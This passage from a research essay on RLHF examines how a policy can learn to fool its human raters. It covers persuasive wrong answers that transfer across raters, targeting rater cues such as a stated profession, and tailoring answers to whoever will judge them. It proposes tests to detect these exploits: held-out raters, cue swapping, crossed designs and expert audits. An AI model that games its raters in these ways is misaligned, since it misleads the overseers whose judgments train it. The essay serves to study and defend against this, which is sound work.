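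These tests treated the majority's label as correct, so they can't show which group judged better. Native speakers may notice insults that others miss, or they may see insults where there are none. Either way, a reward model trained on ratings from only one group would have learned that group's threshold for what counts as an insult.

Raters within the same group also differ in taste and knowledge. One might not know that two medicines interact, and another might dislike bullet points. Ordinary pooling works best on errors like these. But everyone in a pool of generalists might lack the same medical knowledge, so how widely a weakness is shared depends partly on whom the developer hires.

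### Whether an exploit that fools some people fools others

In Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiments, the reward models learned from one set of people and the policy then misled a different set, which is evidence that raters share weaknesses. The faults that Chandna and colleagues found in these experiments weaken that evidence, since a reward model that can't check an answer will reward persuasive writing whoever supplied its training data. But the persuasive writing did mislead people who had played no part in training.

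Research on images offers cleaner tests because experimenters can show the same altered picture to many people. An adversarial image is a picture changed to make an image classifier mislabel it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, searched for small changes to pictures using a classifier and no data from people. Online workers then saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories.

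When the changes to a picture came from a classifier trained to resist such attacks, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original picture. When the changes targeted a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes found with an ordinary classifier had almost no effect on people. An exploit found against a stand-in for human judgment may therefore transfer to real people if the stand-in resembles them closely enough. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference, but raters normally have much longer.

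People are much less susceptible to adversarial images when they can look for as long as they like. In each of three experiments in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed about 390 people two nearly identical versions of a picture, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People picked the version image classifiers favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

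Even a shared bias this small could matter in training, as the example of a 53% preference for bullet points showed.

Researchers disagree about how often the same images fool both people and machines. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that images which fool leading classifiers often fool people too. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement between people and classifiers, and it varied greatly from person to person and image to image. Much of the agreement seemed to come from people guessing based on features such as colour, and it fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answer options.

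Whether people resemble one another matters more for a rater pool. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, made 1,008 images that pairs of classifiers confidently put in different categories, such as lion and race car. Sixty people chose between the two categories, with ten judging each image. The targeted classifiers predicted a person's choice about half the time, no better than chance. The majority choice among the other people predicted it 85% to 87% of the time.

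On the same images, two people agreed 81.3% of the time, while 17 other classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average. So an exploit that a policy finds against a model may fail on people, but one that works on a few people will probably work on most others. The participants were all native English speakers aged 18 to 50 living in the United States, so the study could not detect differences between countries. People may also differ less in what they see than in how they judge text, which depends more on what they have learned.

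### Measured correlations between people's errors

Vision researchers have a standard measure of whether two observers fail on the same items, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) calls error consistency, or κ. It corrects for accuracy with the same formula that Goel and colleagues applied to models, but counts two observers as agreeing whenever both are right or both are wrong. For two equally accurate observers, κ equals the correlation between their errors. The paper also recommends shuffling the items separately for each person, because people make more mistakes when tired, and raters who see the items in the same order will share errors on the last ones.

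*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports an average κ of 0.489 across the 45 pairs of ten people on a test of how they group visual elements. At that correlation, a panel of any size could equal no more than about two independent raters. κ ranged from 0.150 to 0.812 across the pairs, so choosing raters whose errors differ could help a lot.

The programs that Wen and colleagues used give a similar figure. Different people's verdicts on a program had a correlation of 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If the verdicts had only the truth in common, their correlation with one another would have been 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Removing the part due to the truth leaves a correlation of about 0.51 between people's errors. This rough estimate assumes that both correlations cover the same programs.

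Both figures are much higher than the 0.08 to 0.16 that Kohli's estimate for short language items implies, though that estimate probably understates the correlation. The tasks may explain the difference. The programmers all relied on a few simple tests, so a bug that those tests missed fooled most of them. When Zhao and colleagues asked careful students to compare answers to open questions, the students barely agreed with one another. Raters may share errors mostly when a response has a hidden flaw, and disagree when the judgment is a matter of taste. None of these measurements used open-ended responses from a policy trained against the same raters.

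People also seem to make different mistakes from machines. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), 90 people largely agreed on which distorted images were hard to recognize, but error consistency between people and even the best of 52 networks was about half that among people. This gives some support to panels that mix people and models, at least for images.

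### Whether diverse recruitment would help

The case for recruiting a varied pool is that some shared error belongs to groups and will cancel when the developer mixes them. Suppose a rater's total error variance is 1, and that 0.25 of it is shared by people in the same group. Part of that 0.25 is universal, and the rest is specific to the group and unrelated between groups. If the developer draws equally from G groups, the variance that no number of raters can remove is

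universal part + (group part / G)

The inverse of this number is the largest possible effective number of raters. The table gives it for two invented splits.

| Split of the shared variance | One group | Five groups | Unlimited groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 universal, 0.20 group | 4 | 11.1 | 20 |
| 0.20 universal, 0.05 group | 4 | 4.8 | 5 |

Diverse recruitment helps a lot if raters' weaknesses differ between groups, but very little if everyone shares them. Its supporters can point to the differences between countries that Akbulut and colleagues found and to the consistent gaps between groups of annotators. They can also object that most of the evidence for universal weaknesses comes from English speakers in one or two countries. Such studies can show that a weakness is common among their participants, but not that everyone has it.

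The opposing case is that the strongest exploits rely on limits that all raters share. Nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes or check a step they were never shown. A varied pool also makes training favour these exploits, because those that work on only one group earn less reward. If the prompts reveal which group will judge, the policy can still target a minority of raters it can exploit.

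The small size of the known group differences is another reason not to rely on diversity alone. In one of the question experiments, people approved 65% of the wrong answers after the model was trained. If one group approves an exploit at that rate, a second group of equal size would have to approve it less than 35% of the time to bring the combined rate below half, a gap of more than 30 points. The largest gap in the Wikipedia data is 7.1 points, but that is an average over all comments, most of which were probably easy. The gap could be much wider on particular comments, just as one profession might reject an answer that another finds convincing.

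Variety in knowledge and working conditions therefore looks more promising than variety in demographics alone. If half of the raters had an hour and the other half three minutes, the pool would no longer share a time limit. Raters who could see the model's tool calls and sources, or who had professional training in the subject, could reject answers that looked fine to everyone else. If there were few of them, a simple average would still mostly reflect the other raters' judgments, so the developer would have to look at their verdicts separately.

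A transfer experiment on text could settle much of this dispute. Researchers would train a policy on the judgments of raters from one country or profession, then measure how often its wrong answers convinced people from another, with and without a time limit. If the second group rejected most of the wrong answers, recruiting diverse raters would be worth a large share of the budget. If it accepted nearly as many as the first group, the money would be better spent on giving raters more time and better tools.

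## Combining the measures in one pipeline and testing it

Some of these measures interfere with one another. Weighting raters by accuracy requires knowing who made each choice, which anonymity hides. Medians and votes require several people to judge the same response, which leaves fewer labels for new prompts.

### Who can see the raters' names

A developer can weight raters while keeping them anonymous, so long as only the people and programs that check the work can read the separate record of who rated what. Those people and programs use the record to calculate each rater's weight, which can multiply a comparison's contribution to the training loss without appearing in the reward model's input.

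Raj used PRISM's identifiers in a similar way, but only after the reward model had trained on everyone's comparisons without names. He also checked whether six traits, including age, education and political orientation, could replace the identifiers. Only gender had a significant effect after correction for multiple tests, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in raters' baselines. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) had more success with survey questions about raters' online preferences, which helped predict individual ratings without linking them to names. But developers still need identifiers to find an individual careless rater.

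Each rater's identifier should be a random code. *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021) warns that worker IDs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk also identified the same people's accounts elsewhere on Amazon, so searching the web for an ID could turn up that person's product reviews.

Random assignment conflicts with choosing raters for their skill. Liu, Shi and Sun describe methods that pick the comparison and the rater together, so that each label adds as much information as possible. But if one rater gets most of the medical questions, the model can learn to treat a medical prompt as a sign that this rater will judge its answer. A developer can avoid this by choosing the most informative comparisons and then picking a rater at random from all who are qualified.

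Strict filtering can also do more harm than good. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers found that leaving out workers who agreed less with others did not improve the reward model, and dropping the labels that workers felt unsure about made it worse.

### One label per comparison or three

Suppose a developer can afford 30,000 labels. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. At those rates, the labels would cost $3,000 to $21,000 and take 10 to 15 weeks.

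The labels can cover 30,000 comparisons once or 10,000 comparisons three times. The table gives the share of wrong labels on comparisons between an honest response and one with an exploit, assuming the exploit fools each rater independently. In the last column, an expert who is always right settles every comparison on which the three raters disagree.

| Chance that the exploit fools a rater | One label | Majority of three | Three labels, expert settles disagreements |
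|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 21.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Majority voting nearly halves the errors from an exploit that fools a minority of raters, but a reward model may not need the cleaner labels, because it averages over similar comparisons. If the exploit appears in 1% of the work, single labeling gives the developer 300 labels on it, and the exploit wins 20% of them, with a standard error of 2.3 points. Triple labeling gives 100 majority verdicts, and the exploit wins 10.4% of them, with a standard error of 3.1 points. Both win rates are about 13 standard errors below one half, so the evidence against the exploit is equally strong, and single labeling also covers 20,000 more comparisons. Having several raters label the same comparison helps more when an exploit is too rare or too varied for the reward model to average over.

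*Clean or Annotate* (2021) considers the same choice, whether to use 12,000 labels on 12,000 items once each or on 4,000 items three times each. It favors a middle course in which a model trained on single labels flags suspicious ones for people to relabel. This should catch careless mistakes, but if most raters fell for an exploit, the model will have learned it too and won't flag those labels.

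Sending disagreements to an expert stops the exploit that fools 60% of raters much more often than voting does, because all three raters fall for it only 21.6% of the time. *OSReward* (2026) describes a pipeline of this kind for judging AI agents that operate computers. Three of its six annotators, all computer science graduate students, independently labeled each recording and wrote down their reasons, and experienced researchers settled the disagreements. The whole effort took about 800 hours.

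The main drawback is how much of the expert's time this takes. In OpenAI's summarization data, two labelers agreed 72% of the time, which implies that three would disagree on about 42% of comparisons, so an expert would have to settle about 4,200 of every 10,000. The figures in the table also depend on raters making errors independently. If the same kinds of answer fool several raters at once, unanimous mistakes will be more common than the table shows, and the expert will never see them.

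A cheaper design judges most comparisons once and a few many times. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (OpenAI, 2022) generally shared 5% of tasks among ten labelers to check agreement. If that means 5% of comparisons, 30,000 labels would cover about 20,700 comparisons, some 1,030 of them ten times. If it means 5% of labels, 28,500 comparisons would get one label and 150 would get ten. Those 150 are enough to measure agreement in the pool as a whole, but 200 raters would judge fewer than eight of them each on average, too few to tell which raters are accurate.

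A developer can also measure how much one more label helps. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) does this on recorded dialogues that several people had labeled for emotion. It holds out one rater, predicts that rater's label from one other rater's label, then from two, and measures how much the prediction improves. It repeats this for every rater and every subset. Once the improvement becomes small, the developer can use the next label on a new item. However, the method measures success by how well it predicts another rater, so labels that repeat a shared error will look useful.

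It is also hard to combine careful work with a wide pool of raters. When the Skywork researchers added 12 million uncurated comparisons to their training data, the reward model barely improved, while curated data improved it steadily. But fewer than 20 people did the human part of the curation, and a similarly small number produced most of Anthropic's early data. One solution is to have a small trained team write the gold items and settle disagreements, while a larger pool does most of the ordinary comparisons.

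### Figure skating after 2002

Figure skating combined random selection, trimming and anonymity in one system. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French judge said, and later denied, that her federation had pressured her to favor a Russian pair. In 2004 the International Skating Union (ISU), the sport's governing body, adopted a new scoring system. Twelve judges marked each performance, and a computer drew nine of them at random, dropped the highest and lowest of their marks for each element, and averaged the other seven. At senior championships and Grand Prix events, the ISU stopped linking judges' names to their marks to shield them from outside influence.

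Trimming works against a judge acting alone. If one of the nine judges adds two points to a mark and the other eight agree with each other, the trimmed average doesn't change. If two judges do this, one inflated mark remains and raises the average by 0.29 points, compared with 0.44 without trimming.

The random draw did less. Each judge's marks counted 75% of the time, which made a bought vote somewhat less valuable. But the nine judges were drawn from the same twelve people, so on average the draw left their bias unchanged, though it added luck because 220 panels were possible. The draw also could not improve the pool of judges. Before the reform, national federations chose the judges, and more biased judges were more likely to be sent to the Olympics. In ski jumping, where officials chose judges centrally, biased judges were less likely to go.

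Anonymity prevented federations from checking whether a judge had kept a bargain, but it also prevented outsiders from checking for bias. The economist Eric Zitzewitz got around this by using the list of judges on each panel to measure how much better skaters did when a judge from their own country was on it. This advantage reflects both that judge's favoritism and any votes traded with others. It was slightly larger after the reform than before.

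In 2016 the ISU voted to publish the names again. Its outgoing president, Ottavio Cinquanta, opposed the change because he feared collusion would return, according to KSL's *Jan Dijkema elected president of International Skating Union*. With names attached, journalists could measure the bias directly. BuzzFeed News (2018) found that judges favored skaters from their own country by 3.4 points on average at 17 major competitions between October 2016 and December 2017, and by 3.9 points at the 2018 Olympics. Publishing the names therefore did not remove the bias, but Zitzewitz measured it differently, so these figures can't show whether it grew or shrank. The same year, the ISU set up independent panels to look for national bias at major competitions, according to the Associated Press' *ISU passes series of technical reforms for figure skating*.

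A judge who favors compatriots may not be cheating. BuzzFeed News notes that a judge may like a regional style of skating and may not be aware of scoring compatriots higher. A panel also can't rely on its other members to compensate for this bias. In ski jumping, *Nationalistic bias among international experts* (2022) confirmed that judges favored their compatriots between 2010 and 2017, but did not find that the other judges marked those jumpers any differently.

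The comparison with RLHF is loose, because skating's problem was judges who wanted a certain skater to win, whereas a policy learns what its raters like. But a developer could repeat the ISU's mistake with anonymity, which was to hide judges' names from everyone outside, including the people who could have measured the bias. A developer needs to hide raters' names only from the models.

### Predicting the rater from the training data

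The most direct test of anonymity is to train a classifier to name each comparison's rater from the training file exactly as the reward model sees it, with the correct names taken from the separate record. All comparisons from one conversation must fall on the same side of the split between training and test data, or the classifier will name the rater by recognizing the conversation. The developer should then compare the classifier's accuracy with that of always guessing the rater with the most comparisons, and with that of a second classifier trained on shuffled names.

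Running the test first on the prompts alone, and then on the prompts with responses and choices, shows which of these contain clues to the rater's identity. The developer should also try to predict the rater's contractor, country and shift.

If the classifier can identify raters, the data contain rater cues, though the policy may not use them. If it fails, a stronger model might still succeed. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* suggests testing whether people who know an annotator can recognize that person's work, but leaves this to future research because it would raise serious consent and privacy questions.

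### Comparing raters used in training with raters held out

This test splits raters the way Geva and colleagues split writers. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, researchers divided the labelers into five groups with about equal amounts of data. They trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by the other labelers, though an appendix seems to swap these two figures. The models had therefore learned a little about their own labelers, but most of what they learned applied to others from the same pool.

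Testing whether a reward model has overfit to its raters requires measuring its accuracy on new comparisons by both training raters and held-out raters. Raj's reward model was right on 64% of comparisons by 278 PRISM participants it had not seen, but this would indicate overfitting only if its accuracy on new comparisons by the 1,113 training participants was higher.

The held-out raters must stay out of every stage of training. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026), which studies people's judgments of images, the held-out tenth of raters were excluded even from training the numerical representations of the images. The paper also tests on images that nobody had rated in training, since a model can otherwise do well by remembering which images people liked.

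The InstructGPT test covers only the reward model. To test the policy, the developer would train it on judgments from half of the raters, then have both halves compare its answers with those of the model it started from. If its win rate rises among the raters it was trained on but not among the others, it has fitted the first group. Exploit A would show up if Rater 1 were in the training half. Exploit B would show up only if the three raters it fools were mostly on one side of the split, and Exploit C would not show up under any split. The uncertainty in the result depends mainly on how many people are held out, so 10,000 judgments from three held-out raters are much less informative than 1,000 from thirty.

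### Swapping rater cues

Here the developer checks whether the policy responds to cues. The steps are to

1. collect prompts with a possible cue, such as a stated profession, a regional spelling or a stored profile,
2. write a second version of each prompt with a different cue and the same question,
3. have the policy answer each version several times,
4. ask judges who can't see the prompts whether answers to different versions differ more than answers to the same version, and
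5. repeat all of this with the model from before preference training.

Step 5 is necessary because models adapt to users before any rater has judged the models' outputs. Only a difference that grows during preference training suggests that the raters influenced the model.

Some differences between answers are harmless, such as a nurse getting a more technical answer than a patient. A difference is a problem if one version gets a worse answer that its raters would have liked. Such answers may be rare. If the policy uses an exploit in 5% of its answers to prompts with the cue, the developer needs about 60 of those answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

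The test's main weakness is that it covers only the cues somebody thought of. A favorite color seems an unlikely cue, yet the policy trained with simulated users learned to target people by it. The rater-prediction classifier can help find cues that people miss. The words it relies on most are the ones to swap first.

### Splitting the variance with a crossed design

In a crossed design, every rater scores every response. Each score can then be split into parts:

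score(i, j) = average + item(i) + rater(j) + interaction(i, j) + random error

The item part is how much better or worse response i scores across all raters, and the rater part is how generous rater j is. The interaction is rater j's particular opinion of response i, which includes the rater-specific errors and tastes that a policy could fit. A test in which 20 raters each score 100 responses takes 2,000 labels, less than 7% of the budget above.

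With one score from each rater, nobody can separate the interaction from random error, as *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) notes. The developer has to ask raters to score some responses twice. Without the repeats, the variances still give the reliability of an average over J raters:

reliability = item variance / (item variance + (interaction and error variance) / J)

If the item variance is 1 and the combined variance of interaction and error is 1.5, five raters have a reliability of 0.77. Six raters reach 0.80, which the paper treats as adequate for decisions about individuals.

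Shared error inflates reliability, which is another case of the identification limit. If all raters make the same errors, with a variance of 0.5 across responses, these errors count as item variance, and the reliability of five raters rises from 0.77 to 0.83. A low value can also mislead. In the same paper, the one quality with a reliability below 0.80 fell short because nearly every model scored close to the top of the scale. Late in training, when a policy's responses are all similar, reliability may drop even if the raters are as good as before.

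A crossed design can also detect tailoring. Suppose ten raters each write ten prompts, and all ten score all hundred answers. If the policy tailors its answers to whoever wrote the prompt, raters will score answers to their own prompts higher than expected, given how generously they score and the answer's average score. Raters may favor these answers even without tailoring because they know what they meant to ask, so the developer has to run the same test on the model from before preference training and compare the results.

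The largest recent crossed test, *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026), combined 11 open models with different wordings and scoring methods to make 880 raters, and applied all of them to 189 interviews. Stable differences between the people interviewed explained 10.5% of the variance in scores, the choice of model 30%, and the interaction between person and model 8.1%. Reliability was 0.11 for a single model, wording and format, and averaging over all of them raised it to only 0.53. Much of the unreliability came from some models giving higher scores to everybody, which would cancel in comparisons between people scored by the same model.

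These results might differ considerably for human raters. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) separately analyzed two human and seven AI raters of the same essays, and a developer who uses both kinds of rater should also analyze them separately. Each writer in the study completed more than one task, which makes it possible to separate a rater's view of a writer from the rater's strictness on a kind of task.

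### Checking the pool against an outside standard

To look for errors that the whole pool shares, the developer samples the latest policy's answers, including many that earned very high reward, and gives them to outside experts who have more time and should not see the pool's verdicts. The developer then tracks the share of answers that the pool approves and the experts reject. If that share grows as training continues, the policy is learning to exploit the pool.

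This works only if the experts are clearly better than the raters. In the summarization project, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Expert judgments that inconsistent can reveal a gross failure, but they can't show whether the labelers or the researchers judged a close case better. Checking against experts also misses any exploit that fools the experts.

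Lin compared raters with an outside standard, the patients' own answers to a depression questionnaire. When reasonably accurate raters each had to select the same number of patients, two raters differed on 18% of patients, but a rater and the questionnaire differed on 24%. The raters shared errors that could not be seen by comparing them only with each other.

A small outside sample can correct some rater errors. Lin used the questionnaire results of 40 patients to reset each rater's threshold so that the rater flagged about the right share of people. Accuracy on the other patients rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between raters fell from 40% to 20%. The correction fixed raters who were too lenient or too strict overall, but not their mistakes about individual patients.

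Some corrections also stopped working on new data. Lin calculated how much each rater had overrated the first interviews on average, then subtracted that amount from the rater's scores on 86 new ones. The median share of patients flagged fell from 51% to 23%, below the 34% who were above the threshold on the questionnaire. The new interviews differed only in having an automated interviewer and automatic transcripts. A policy's answers change more than that over a training run, so a developer would have to repeat the expert check on each new round of answers.
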